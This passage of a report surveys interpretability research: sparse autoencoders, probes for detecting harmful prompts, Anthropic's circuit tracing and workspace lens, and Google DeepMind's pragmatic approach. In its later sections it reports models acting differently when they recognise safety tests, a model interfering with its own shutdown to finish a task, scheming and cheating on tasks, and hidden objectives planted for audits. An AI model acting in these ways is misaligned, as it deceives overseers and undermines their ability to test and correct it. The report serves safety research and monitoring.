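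The ratio helps in judging how generous the grant was, but it isn't the share of revenue that OpenAI spends on safety, because the grant pays for none of the company's own researchers or experiments. A lab that paid 100 safety researchers an average of $500,000 a year would spend $50 million on their pay alone, nearly seven times the grant. The grant is also a single commitment, while revenue comes in every year. OpenAI supports other outside research too, including $2 million set aside for studies of AI and mental health, which drew more than 1,000 applications. Those studies concern the effects of current products, so they mostly fall outside technical safety research, but the number of applications shows that far more researchers want such money than one small programme can support.

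The OpenAI Foundation could become a much larger funder of safety research. In March 2026, it promised to invest at least $1 billion of its $25 billion commitment within 12 months. One of its main priorities is AI resilience, which includes safety research and is led by OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba. The Foundation has not said how much will go to safety research, but even 1% of that $1 billion would be $10 million, more than OpenAI gave to the Alignment Project.

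Anthropic's main contribution is its fellowship programme, but the index has no total cost for it. Glass.ai included safety fellows in its staff estimate, while the institute treats Anthropic's fellowships as support for outside research, so a comparison between labs that added the two together would count the same people twice.

Outside researchers sometimes need access to a model more than they need money. Interpretability researchers have to examine a model's activations, which they can do with downloadable weights but not with an ordinary paid subscription to a closed model. DeepSeek also releases versions of its models saved partway through training, so outsiders can study how a behaviour develops. A lab that gives no grants may therefore still make a good deal of safety research possible, even if it published the weights for other reasons.

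Much outside funding goes to subjects the labs already study, though it could also widen the range of methods the field tries. Anthropic's fellows work on scalable oversight, mechanistic interpretability, model organisms, AI control, security and model welfare, or whether AI systems have interests that matter morally. The Google DeepMind fund's reported priorities also include scalable oversight and mechanistic interpretability, along with dangerous-capability evaluations and "robust safety guarantees". The last of these is close to safety-by-design research, which accounted for only 2 of the 80 papers in the survey by Delaney and colleagues. If the fund is as large as reported, even a modest share of it could make a noticeable difference to such a small area.

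## Sparse autoencoders and why Google DeepMind cut back on them

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all invested heavily in sparse autoencoders (SAEs) in 2023 and 2024 to read a model's activations. In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced it was cutting back on them. The team also published the experiment that contributed to the decision, so outsiders can judge how well the evidence supports it.

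### Why single neurons are hard to read

Researchers often can't interpret a model's activations, which are long lists of numbers, by finding what makes each neuron active. Many neurons respond to several seemingly unrelated concepts, as Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues explain in *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*. If a neuron responds to legal documents, Korean text and cake recipes, a researcher who sees it active can't tell which of the three the model has detected.

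A common explanation is the superposition hypothesis, which Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) summarise in *Scaling Monosemanticity*. It holds that a model represents a concept as a direction in the space of its activations, meaning a pattern across many neurons. With 1,000 neurons, there is room for only 1,000 directions at right angles to each other, but for far more that are almost at right angles. A model can therefore represent more concepts than it has neurons, and each neuron takes part in many of them.

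### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE is a small network that researchers train on the activations of a finished language model. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) set out the standard formulas in *Gemma Scope*. First, an encoder turns the activations x into a much longer list of numbers, f:

f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

W_enc is a grid of weights, b_enc is a list of offsets, and σ is a function that sets low values to zero. Researchers often call the entries of f "latents", to distinguish them from the features that the language model itself uses. A decoder then rebuilds an approximation of the original activations, x̂, from the latents:

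x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

Each column of W_dec is the direction for one latent. The decoder multiplies each direction by its latent's value and adds the results to a fixed offset, b_dec.

Training adjusts the weights and offsets to make a quantity called the loss as small as possible:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λS(f)

The first part is the squared reconstruction error, and the second is a penalty for using many latents. In early SAEs, S(f) was the sum of the latents' values, while in Gemma Scope it is the number of nonzero latents. The constant λ sets the penalty's weight. Without a penalty, an SAE could reconstruct the activations well by using thousands of latents at once, which would be no easier to interpret than the neurons.

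As a simple example of the trade-off, suppose a model has only two activations and the SAE has three latents. The first latent stands for bridges and has the direction (1, 0), the second stands for San Francisco and has the direction (0, 1), and the third stands for the Golden Gate Bridge and has the direction (0.6, 0.8). A sentence about the Golden Gate Bridge produces the activations x = (3, 4.5).

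If the rows of W_enc are the same three directions, W_enc x is (3, 4.5, 5.4). Adding offsets of (−5, −5, 0) gives (−2, −0.5, 5.4), and setting the negative values to zero gives f = (0, 0, 5.4). With b_dec at zero, the decoder multiplies (0.6, 0.8) by 5.4 and gets x̂ = (3.24, 4.32). This is close to the original, with a squared error of 0.09.

The values f = (3, 4.5, 0) would rebuild x perfectly, but they use two latents instead of one. If the penalty counts active latents and λ is 0.5, the loss is 0.59 with one latent and 1.0 with two, so training favors the one-latent description. If λ is 0.05, the losses are 0.14 and 0.10, so training favors the two-latent description. Researchers have to choose λ without knowing which description matches the concepts the model uses.

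Researchers don't have to label the data or choose the concepts before training. Afterwards, they work out what each latent responds to by looking at the texts that activate it, often with the help of another language model.

### How three labs came to bet on the method

Anthropic showed in 2023 that SAEs could find understandable features in a tiny one-layer language model. In May 2024, Templeton and colleagues applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, which Anthropic was selling at the time. They trained three SAEs, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active per token (a word or part of a word), and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variation in the model's activations.

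One latent responded most strongly to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge. It also responded to pictures of the bridge, although the SAE's training data contained only text. Other latents responded to deception, power-seeking and security flaws in computer code, which suggested uses in safety. Templeton and colleagues warned against drawing strong conclusions from these latents, since a model can represent the concept of lying without lying. They also found that about 65% of the latents in the largest SAE were "dead", meaning that they were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens, which left roughly 12 million working ones.

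OpenAI followed in June 2024, when Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) described an SAE for GPT-4 in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*. They trained it with 16 million latents on 40 billion tokens. Instead of using a penalty, they controlled the number of active latents directly by keeping only the k largest values and zeroing the rest. This TopK design made training simpler, and other changes left few latents dead.

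SAEs were also the main subject of Google DeepMind's interpretability work. In an early progress update, the team gave its two main goals as scaling SAEs to larger models and doing basic research on them. It then worked on a fault called shrinkage. When the penalty depends on the latents' values, training can reduce the loss by making every value slightly too low. In the toy case, with λ at 0.5 and only the third latent active, that latent's best value would be 5.15 instead of 5.4. The Gated SAE, introduced by Rajamanoharan and colleagues in 2024, applies the penalty only to the choice of which latents are active, not to the estimate of how active they are. It needed about half as many active latents for a comparable reconstruction.

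Later that year, Lieberum and colleagues released Gemma Scope, a set of more than 400 SAEs for Google's downloadable Gemma 2 models. The SAEs had more than 30 million latents in total, and training them took over 20% of the computing power OpenAI used to train GPT-3. The team hoped the release would let researchers without that much computing power do more ambitious work.

Neel Nanda, who leads the Google DeepMind team, later wrote in an online exchange with Sam Marks of Anthropic that researchers had hoped SAEs would find concepts nobody had thought to look for, represent each one cleanly and, ideally, leave nothing out. Marks added that many people saw SAEs as a step towards "enumerative safety", a plan that would need an exhaustive and accurate account of what a model computes.

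### The test of March 2025

Nobody has a list of the concepts a language model uses, so researchers had mostly judged SAEs by indirect measures such as reconstruction accuracy. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind wanted to know whether SAEs were useful for a practical task that matters even to people with no interest in interpretability. They chose the task of detecting harmful intent in users' prompts to a chatbot, including prompts with jailbreaks.

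The team compared SAEs with linear probes, which are much simpler. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results to get a score. Researchers set the weights by training the probe on labelled examples, in this case harmful and harmless prompts. To make a probe from an SAE, they used the values of one or a few latents instead of the activations.

Smith and colleagues thought the SAE probes might outperform ordinary linear probes on unfamiliar prompts, though they did not expect this on prompts like those in the training data. An ordinary linear probe can use every activation, so it may pick up accidental differences between the harmful and harmless examples. A probe limited to a few meaningful concepts should be less likely to do so.

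The training data combined harmful requests from the HarmBench collection with ordinary instructions from the Alpaca dataset. The team added four jailbreaks to harmful prompts, including role-play scenarios and a string of characters designed to defeat a model's safeguards. It also made some harmful-looking prompts harmless, for example by asking the model only to count the words in them. A prompt with a jailbreak still counted as harmful even if the model complied.

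The unfamiliar prompts came from other sources, including a second collection of harmful requests and a set of innocent prompts that look toxic. They also used two new jailbreaks and two new harmless disguises, such as a request to repeat the text in capital letters. There were 4,046 prompts for training, 1,014 for validation and 3,850 unfamiliar ones.

The team tested the probes on the 9-billion-parameter chat version of Gemma 2, using activations from layer 20 of 42. They scored each probe by AUROC, the probability that it gives a randomly chosen harmful prompt a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect probe gives 1.

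| Probe | Prompts like those in training | Unfamiliar prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on the activations | 1.0 | 0.999 |
| One SAE latent | Could not fit even the training data | Below the linear probe |
| About 20 SAE latents | Nearly perfect | Distinctly worse than the linear probe |
| Linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction | 0.002 below the linear probe | 0.048 below the linear probe |

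The linear probe made almost no mistakes on either kind of prompt. The SAE probes did worse than the linear probe on the unfamiliar prompts, where the team had thought they might have an advantage. The last row of the table suggests that this is partly because an SAE's approximate reconstruction leaves out some information that is useful for recognising harmful intent.

Smith and colleagues suspected that the Gemma Scope SAEs had been trained on too little conversation, so they trained them further on chat data. This closed about half the gap to the linear probe, and the best single latent nearly matched the probe in some cases. They also tried several other training variants, which made no clear difference.

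The SAEs also helped the linear probe. While inspecting the latents, the team noticed that one of the best at separating harmful from harmless prompts was responding to question marks. The harmless prompts from Alpaca included questions, but the harmful ones were all instructions. The team removed such differences from the data before the final comparison. Otherwise, the linear probe might have learned to rely on question marks and done worse on the unfamiliar prompts.

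The test also covers only one concept in one fairly small model, so it can't establish how SAEs perform at detection in general. The linear probe scored so close to 1 that no other method could have beaten it by a meaningful amount, so the size of the gap is more informative than the fact that SAEs lost. The SAEs could still have matched the probe, and Smith and colleagues would have treated a close second place as a good sign.

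### What the team decided

Smith and colleagues announced that they were "deprioritising fundamental SAE research for the moment". They said the change would last "at least for the short term" and set no date for a return. They would consider returning if they found an especially important and tractable problem, or if someone made significant progress on the main faults of SAEs.

The team stepped back from "fundamental" research, meaning work to understand and improve SAEs, but kept using them as a tool. It expected them to remain useful in some situations and said that other people should still work on them. But it no longer expected them to transform interpretability, and it speculated that the field had invested too much in them. Its new subjects included models deliberately trained to deceive and models that reason before they answer.

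Smith and colleagues called the probing results "disheartening but not enough to pivot on their own", and Nanda told Marks that several other things had also changed his mind. One was a series of failures at practical tasks. For example, researchers had tried to make a model unlearn its knowledge of bioweapons by holding the related latents at fixed values, but simpler methods worked better. Other researchers had tried to steer a model's behaviour with SAEs, also with disappointing results. Nanda thought that the few successes were mostly contrived or limited to discovery. He argued that if SAEs were as good as people had hoped, it should not be so hard to find good uses for them.

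His other reason was that the faults of SAEs were becoming clearer with further study. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby, 2025) describes several. One is that SAEs miss some of the concepts a model knows. Claude 3 Sonnet could name every London borough, but even Anthropic's SAE with 34 million latents had features for only about 60% of them. Researchers also found that two SAEs trained on the same data from different random starting points learn substantially different features, which is hard to reconcile with the hope that an SAE finds the one true list of a model's concepts.

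Another fault is absorption, where a specific latent activates in place of a general one that should also be active. In the toy case, the sentence was about a bridge, but the bridge latent had a value of zero because the Golden Gate Bridge latent let the autoencoder describe the activations with fewer active latents. A researcher who used the bridge latent to find every sentence about bridges would miss that one. If a latent for deception had the same gap, a safety monitor that relied on it could miss some kinds of deception without any warning.

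### A wider test of probing

The most extensive evidence on detection comes from a parallel study, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025). Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues compared SAE probes with ordinary methods on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as determining whether a headline had appeared on a front page or whether an athlete played basketball. They used the Gemma Scope SAEs and repeated their main experiments on Meta's Llama 3.1 with TopK SAEs, a design OpenAI had introduced.

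They asked whether a researcher who already had five standard methods would gain anything by adding SAE probes. For each task, they picked the method that did best on a validation set and then measured its score on separate test data, so that a method couldn't win only because they had tried many versions and reported the luckiest. With plenty of data, SAE probes did best on validation for 14 of the 113 tasks, but adding them slightly lowered the average test score.

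Kantamneni and colleagues then tried four harder conditions where they thought SAEs might help:

- very few training examples, in some cases only two
- many more examples of one answer than of the other
- wrong labels on up to half of the training examples
- test data that differed from the training data, for example because it was in another language

SAEs did not meaningfully improve average performance in any of the four, and they often did worse than a standard linear probe when the test data differed from the training data. One latent shows how this could happen. It detected "living room" in English almost perfectly, scoring 0.99, but scored only 0.64 when the researchers translated the prompts into French, and it did not respond to the French phrase at all. Its English description, "mentions of living rooms", did not mention this limitation.

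Anthropic researchers had earlier found that SAE probes were slightly better than ordinary probes at detecting biology-related misuse. Kantamneni and colleagues think the choice of comparison may explain why that result differed from theirs. The Anthropic probes combined information from the whole prompt, while an ordinary probe often reads only the last token. When Kantamneni and colleagues let only the SAE probes use the whole prompt, the SAE probes won on 19.6% of the tasks. When the ordinary probes could use it too, the figure fell to 8.7%.

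Most of this study's 113 tasks had nothing to do with harmful intent, so Google DeepMind's result is much less likely to be peculiar to one task. But the two studies are not fully independent, because Nanda and Rajamanoharan worked on both, and both relied mainly on Gemma Scope. Smith and colleagues also cite a finding by Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, that linear probes beat SAE probes at detecting deception. Together, these results are good evidence that a lab with labelled examples of a known danger should start with a linear probe. Linear probes also take far less compute, since nobody has to train an SAE first.

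### Discovery instead of detection

Marks argued that the probing experiments tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few concepts, and did not really test SAEs. Even if an SAE divided activations perfectly into human concepts, he would not necessarily expect a probe on a few of its latents to work much better on unfamiliar data. He thought the negative results should lower people's opinion of interpretability as a whole, not just of SAEs.

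Smith and colleagues had already conceded part of this, writing that they were no longer sure whether even an ideal SAE should beat a linear probe on unfamiliar prompts. They could not tell from the experiment whether "harmful intent" was too fuzzy a category for any small set of concepts to capture, or whether their SAEs had failed to learn the right concepts. Nanda replied to Marks that either explanation would be bad for SAEs in practice. Safety teams need to detect harmful intent, and a simple probe could do so when an SAE could not.

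A stronger argument for SAEs is that they may turn up something nobody thought to look for, as one did with the question marks. An SAE needs no labels, whereas a linear probe must be trained on labelled examples and so can't reveal a danger that nobody has imagined. Nanda accepted that most of the interesting applications of SAEs involved this kind of discovery, but he was unsure whether they justified making SAEs the field's central focus.

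Anthropic tried this kind of search in a 2025 exercise that Marks calls an "auditing game". Teams had to find a hidden objective in a model, a problem similar to the one safety researchers would face if a model had secretly acquired its own aims. Researchers have to suspect a particular objective before they can train a probe for it. Techniques based on SAEs initially seemed to be among the best for this work.

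Researchers found that semantic search, a simpler method that finds passages of text by their meaning, was also good at finding clues in the training data. Marks concluded that people can understand training data without interpretability more easily than he had realised. The exercise therefore shows that SAEs can help with discovery, but not that they are necessary for it. Semantic search requires access to the training data, so an outside auditor who has only the model would have to look for evidence elsewhere.

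Discoveries about datasets have a similar weakness. Kantamneni and colleagues used an SAE to find a flaw in one dataset, where AI-written text tended to end in a full stop and human-written text in a space. They later found the same flaw by running an ordinary probe on millions of tokens and looking at what it responded to. The SAE's remaining advantage was convenience, since its latents already had public descriptions online.

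Marks thought that most of the value of interpretability lay in correcting a model when suitable data does not exist. Suppose a program guesses people's professions from short biographies and relies partly on their gender. A researcher could find the latents that represent gender and switch them off, without needing labelled examples that separate gender from profession. Marks and his colleagues had done this in an earlier study. Deleting gendered words from the biographies was later found to work well too, but he argued that this showed only that the task was too easy. A harder case without such a shortcut would be a better test of his argument.

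### Tests since the decision

O'Neill and colleagues suggested in August 2025 that SAEs had performed badly because researchers trained them on too wide a range of text. An SAE has a limited number of latents, so on general text it learns common patterns and misses specialised ones. The team trained SAEs for two Gemma 2 models on about 195,000 medical questions and answers. These SAEs explained up to 20% more of the variation in the activations than the Gemma Scope SAEs did, and their latents matched recognisable medical concepts such as infectious mononucleosis.

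Narrow SAEs are a promising way to reduce the number of missing features, but they don't resolve Google DeepMind's objection, because O'Neill and colleagues compared their SAEs with other SAEs, not with linear probes on a practical task. Narrow SAEs are also less appealing for discovery, because someone must first decide which subject to study.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, February 2026) also casts doubt on the usual measures of success. Because a real model's true features are unknown, the researchers made artificial activations from 3,200 features they had chosen themselves, with about 20 active at a time. They gave each SAE exactly 3,200 latents and the correct level of sparsity, which is more help than a researcher would have with a real model. They tested one version in which every feature was equally common and a more realistic one in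 which some features were common and others extremely rare.

| SAE design | True features found, all equally common | True features found, realistic mix |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 99.9% | 43% |
| JumpReLU, BatchTopK and Matryoshka | Almost none | 7% to 9% |

In the realistic version, all four designs explained about 71% of the variation in the activations, but three of them found no more than 9% of the features. An SAE can therefore score well on reconstruction while missing nearly all the concepts it is supposed to find. This makes it harder to interpret figures such as the 65% Anthropic reported for Claude 3 Sonnet, or the improvement O'Neill and colleagues found with medical text.

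The SAEs found almost only common features and missed rare ones. This is a particular problem for safety, because a tendency to deceive might affect a model's activations only rarely.

The choice of SAE design made a large difference, so Gemma Scope's use of JumpReLU could in principle explain part of Google DeepMind's disappointment. But Kantamneni and colleagues reached similar conclusions when probing with TopK SAEs on Llama, which counts against this explanation. They also compared eight designs directly and found that the newer ones were only slightly better, by a margin that was not statistically significant.

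Korznikov and colleagues also tested SAEs on real language models. They compared normal SAEs with versions that could learn much less, because some of their weights stayed at or near random starting values. If the standard tests measure whether an SAE has found real concepts, the normal SAEs should have won easily. Instead, the scores were close:

| Test | Restricted SAEs | Normal SAEs |
|---|---|---|
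| Variation explained | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Whether a description predicts when a latent is active | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Detecting a concept with a few latents | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Changing one fact without changing others | 0.73 | 0.72 |

These results are consistent with SAEs learning something. On several tests, the closest match came from the mildest restriction, which left room for a good deal of learning by letting each latent's direction turn up to about 37 degrees from its random start. When the researchers fixed the directions completely, the variation explained fell to 0.58. Korznikov and colleagues describe their findings as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not a rejection of the method. Their artificial features were independent of each other, unlike the concepts in a real model, though they argue that realistic connections would only make the task harder.

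The evidence since March 2025 has therefore strengthened Google DeepMind's case against treating an SAE as a reliable list of a model's concepts. It bears much less on whether an imperfect list can help people discover problems. Anthropic continued to build on related methods to trace the steps of a model's computation, work that did not need a complete list to be worthwhile. To test directly whether SAEs help people find problems, researchers could give several teams the same model, time and access to data, provide SAEs to only half of the teams, and compare how many hidden flaws each group found.

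## Where interpretability research went after March 2025

After Google DeepMind cut back on sparse autoencoders (SAEs), the three labs that had invested in the method took different approaches. Anthropic kept trying to work out the steps of a model's computation. Google DeepMind's team chose particular safety problems and tried simple tools on them first. OpenAI trained small experimental models designed to be easier to understand.

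| Lab | Aim | Method | Main result | Use on production models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Understand how a model reaches its answers | Trace links between features; read and edit concepts inside the model | Editing an unspoken intermediate step often changes the answer | Audits of Claude before release |
| Google DeepMind | Solve particular safety problems | Set a measurable task and try the simplest tool first | Simple tools often do as well as elaborate ones, or better | Misuse detection in Gemini |
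| OpenAI | Build models that people can read | Train with nearly all connections set to zero | Much smaller circuits for simple tasks | None for the sparse models, which are far too small |

### Anthropic's circuit tracing

An SAE lists features that are active in a model, but it doesn't show how one feature leads to another. Anthropic published a method for finding those links, called circuit tracing, in March 2025. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues explained it in *Circuit Tracing*, and Lindsey and colleagues applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. It has five steps:

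1. Researchers train a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the SAE. An SAE rebuilds the activations it receives, while a transcoder imitates part of the model's calculation, using features that people can hope to understand.
2. They run the model on a single prompt and substitute the transcoder for the part it imitates. They copy the rest from the original run, including the attention patterns, which control how information moves between words. They also add a correction for the transcoder's errors.
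3. They calculate how much each feature contributes to later ones. With everything else fixed, this is simple multiplication. A feature with a value of 3 and a link of strength 0.5 contributes 1.5.
4. They remove the features that barely affect the answer and group similar ones by hand. This leaves a diagram called an attribution graph.
5. They change some of the features in the original model and check whether the answer changes as the diagram predicts.

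In one example, the researchers asked Claude for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph showed that "Dallas" activated features for Texas, which combined with features for naming a capital to produce the answer, "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, the answer changed to "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the model used Texas as an intermediate step, though the graph also contained a weaker direct link from Dallas to Austin.

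However, the method gave Lindsey and colleagues a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Because they copied the model's attention patterns, their graphs also couldn't show why it had moved information from one word to another.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued for speeding up this work in an April 2025 essay, *The Urgency of Interpretability*. He thought that AI systems as capable as "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" might arrive in 2026 or 2027, and that it would be unacceptable for people not to understand how they worked. He wanted something like a brain scan for AI, which could check a finished model for tendencies such as lying or seeking power. He expected the field to get there within five to ten years but feared that would be too late, so he set Anthropic the goal of reliably detecting most model problems by 2027.

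It will be hard to tell whether Anthropic has met that goal, because nobody can count the problems that researchers have missed in an ordinary model.

Anthropic's goal of tracing whole computations also doesn't require a complete account of a model, and not all its researchers think interpretability needs one to be useful. Sam Marks of Anthropic doubted that a complete account would be much more valuable than a rough one. In the online discussion of Google DeepMind's SAE results, he argued that if interpretability was ever going to be useful, vague and approximate interpretability should be useful already.

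### The 2026 workspace paper

In Anthropic's next major result, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) found a small set of internal representations of concepts that Claude can put into words and also uses for reasoning. They compared this set to the "global workspace" proposed in neuroscience, a shared space that the brain's many separate, specialised processes can all use. According to that theory, information becomes conscious when it enters this space. The researchers take no position on whether Claude has experiences.

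The researchers found these representations with a tool they call the Jacobian lens. For each layer of the model, the lens estimates which words a pattern of activations makes the model more likely to produce, either immediately or later in the text. The first step is to calculate an average:

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final / ∂h_ℓ

Here h_ℓ stands for the activations at layer ℓ and h_final for those at the last layer. The fraction measures how much a small change in h_ℓ would change h_final. Gurnee and colleagues averaged it over 1,000 texts, and over the current position and all later ones in each text. The result from a single text would mix a pattern's general effect with its particular use in that text, and averaging mostly leaves the general effect.

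They then apply the average to the activations they want to read:

lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

The norm function rescales the numbers, W_U turns them into a score for every token in the model's vocabulary, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The tokens with the highest probabilities serve as a readable description of the activations. For example, when Claude read code with a bug that nobody had pointed out, the lens listed "ERROR", according to Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary of the paper.

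An older tool, the logit lens, applies the unembedding matrix W_U directly to the activations of an earlier layer. It works well in the last few layers but poorly before that, partly because it accounts only for the next word. When a model processes "Michael Jordan", it may retrieve "basketball" long before it is likely to write the word. The Jacobian lens is better at finding such concepts because it also accounts for later words.

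#### Editing the workspace

Finding a concept in the activations doesn't prove that the model uses it, so Gurnee and colleagues swapped concepts and checked whether the answers changed. Each word in the lens has its own direction in the activations. Suppose a model has three activations, with "spider" as the direction (1, 0, 0) and "ant" as (0, 1, 0). Swapping the two concepts changes activations of (5, 1, 7) to (1, 5, 7). The third number stays the same because the swap changes only the two chosen directions.

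In one test, researchers asked Claude for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. The lens showed "spider", although the word appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced "spider" with "ant", Claude answered 6 instead of 8. Across 50 questions with an unstated intermediate step, such replacements produced the intended new answer 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5, and 70% of the time in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

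Gurnee and colleagues tested whether the swap had changed the answer directly, which could happen if the "spider" direction contained a trace of "8". They compared swapping the intermediate concept with swapping the answer itself. Swapping the concept took effect about 17% earlier in the network, which suggests that the model used the intermediate concept before it computed the answer.

They also compared the workspace with the rest of the activations. They used a different method to find the direction for each intermediate concept, then split it into a part inside the workspace and a part outside. The inside part explained only about 10% to 15% of the direction's variance. Swapping it changed the answer on 61% of 90 prompts, while swapping the much larger outside part did so on 28%. When the researchers held the relevant workspace concepts fixed, swapping the outside part worked only 6%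 of the time, so most of its effect passed through the workspace.

Models can do some tasks without relying on the workspace. When Claude read a Spanish passage and the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in its workspace, it identified the language as French and named Victor Hugo as an author who wrote in it, but it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish when asked. Removing the ten strongest workspace concepts at each position, across a wide band of layers, reduced accuracy on multi-step questions to almost zero but barely affected accuracy on multiple-choice questions or on judging whether a text was positive or negative.

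The same removal hurt Claude's performance on school mathematics less when Claude wrote out its working than when it had to answer at once. Gurnee and colleagues think this is because the model doesn't have to hold the steps internally if it writes them down. The lens could therefore complement chain-of-thought monitoring by picking up steps that a model doesn't write down.

But the lens would still miss some of them, because it can name only concepts that correspond to a single token, and many important concepts take several. Gurnee and colleagues also warn that a model might carry out a well-practised form of misbehaviour without using the workspace, just as Claude continued the Spanish passage without it. The absence of suspicious words in the lens's output is therefore weak evidence that a model is safe.

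#### An outside check

Anthropic invited outside experts to review the paper and published their responses as *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. In the first response, Dehaene and Naccache, two neuroscientists who helped develop the workspace theory, call the finding a landmark but caution that Claude lacks a body and an enduring memory of past events, among other differences from people.

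A model's account of its own reasoning can be wrong, as Anthropic's circuit-tracing work found with addition. Claude added two numbers by estimating the rough total and working out the last digit separately, but when researchers asked how it had done so, it described the usual schoolbook method of carrying the one. Although the workspace supplies much of what a model can report, researchers still need to examine the model itself rather than rely on its answers.

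Nanda's review is the most useful for judging the safety claims because he and two junior researchers tried to repeat the experiments on Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 27B. They reproduced several results, including those on translation between languages, though some effects were weak. On questions with an intermediate step, swapping the answer always worked better than swapping the intermediate concept, possibly because the questions were too easy. Their experiments on rhyme and arithmetic failed. Nanda thinks his team's mistakes or the weaker model may explain this, so the failures don't refute the original results, but it remains unclear how well the details apply outside Claude.

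Even so, Nanda was convinced that models have some kind of working memory and that the lens gives partial access to it. He expects the lens to be good at suggesting explanations for odd behaviour but worse at confirming them, and to give many false alarms. It also needs little data or compute. His team used only 25 short texts for the average, and a trial on a Qwen model with 397 billion parameters took about an hour on eight chips.

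In his review, Nanda also distinguishes finding the variables in a computation from finding the algorithm that connects them. The lens finds variables, while circuit tracing is an attempt to find the algorithm. The lens can show that Claude had the concept of a spider before it answered, but not how it got from webs to spiders or from spiders to eight legs. Anthropic's most convincing recent result is therefore narrower than the company's aim of understanding whole computations.

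### Google DeepMind's pragmatic interpretability

By the time the podcaster Rob Wiblin interviewed him in July 2025, Nanda had given up hope that interpretability would fully reverse-engineer AI models. That December, his team at Google DeepMind set out its new approach in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. The team recommends that researchers start with a "North Star", a goal that would help make advanced AI safe. They should then choose a proxy task, something they can measure on today's models that tracks progress towards that goal. They should try the simplest methods first, such as changing the prompt or reading the model's written reasoning, and develop more complicated ones only if those fail.

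The team's main example was Anthropic's pre-release testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the measured rate of misaligned behaviour unexpectedly fell to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests and behaved well in them, so the result was weak evidence of how it would behave elsewhere.

Anthropic's researchers responded with a steering vector, which Nanda (2025) explained in the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. The researchers recorded the model's activations on a prompt saying that it was in a test and on another saying that it was talking to a real user. The difference between the two sets of activations gave an approximate direction for "this is a test". When they subtracted that direction from the activations and repeated the safety tests, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to roughly 8%.

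Here, the goal is to stop future models from behaving differently when tested, and the proxy task is to suppress that behaviour in a current model. Google DeepMind drew several lessons from the work. Nobody could have done it on earlier models that were bad at recognising tests. The researchers didn't need to understand most of what Sonnet 4.5 was doing. Despite years of investment in SAEs, the best direction came from a single pair of prompts.

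The 8% figure is uncertain because subtracting a direction can have side effects, so some of the bad behaviour might come from the edit rather than from a hidden tendency in the model. Google DeepMind acknowledges that ruling this out is a core difficulty in such work. But the 0% figure was clearly misleading, and steering gave Anthropic a second measurement that depended less on whether the model recognised the test.

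#### Why the team changed course

The team was disappointed with progress towards full reverse-engineering, its own and other people's. SAE reconstructions still had substantial errors that showed no sign of disappearing. When researchers disabled one part of a network, other parts often compensated, which made it hard to tell what the disabled part did. Models had also begun to solve problems through long chains of reasoning and repeated use of outside tools, so explaining a single answer could mean explaining thousands of steps.

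Safety problems had also become easier to study directly. Newer models sometimes schemed or cheated on tasks without being specially trained to, and researchers had better ways to plant hidden goals in model organisms. The team also thinks advanced AI could arrive within two to five years, so it favours research that would be useful by then. But it argues that research with frequent feedback makes faster progress even if advanced AI takes much longer to arrive.

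A proxy task can also mislead. Google DeepMind gives the example of a lie detector that catches a model only when the model openly plans to lie. It would score perfectly on a test of such cases but miss any model that deceived more subtly. The team therefore recommends that researchers try to break their own tests and replace a proxy task when it stops tracking the real goal.

Some researchers object more fundamentally that important discoveries often come from curiosity, before anyone knows how they will be useful. If every project has to beat simple methods on a current task, a deep but slow line of research may look like a failure. Google DeepMind does let researchers follow their curiosity, usually for about two weeks, before asking them to find a task that tests whether they have learned something. Nanda's team, for example, looked through records of Gemini 3's training just to see what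 strange behaviour they contained.

Two weeks is too short for a project like circuit tracing, which required researchers to build new tools before they could explain anything. Google DeepMind calls full reverse-engineering "one bet among several" and argues that an additional researcher would probably achieve more elsewhere, though it doesn't say such work should stop. This advice depends partly on what others are doing, because if every lab followed it, hardly anyone would pursue full reverse-engineering.

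#### What the team did with the approach

One of the team's own projects used a simple method to explain a model's behaviour. Other researchers had found that some models would interfere with attempts to shut them down so that they could finish a task, which looked like a desire for self-preservation. In July 2025, Rajamanoharan and Nanda investigated this behaviour in Gemini 2.5 Pro by reading its reasoning and changing the prompt, without needing to examine any activations. When they stated clearly that allowing the shutdown took priority over the task, the model stopped resisting, so conflicting instructions explained the behaviour better than self-preservation did.

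The team also kept working on linear probes, the simple classifiers that had outperformed SAEs at detecting harmful requests. In January 2026, it reported that its research had informed the use of probes against misuse in public versions of Gemini. Probes suit this job because they reuse activations the model has already produced, so they need much less computation than having a second model read every conversation.

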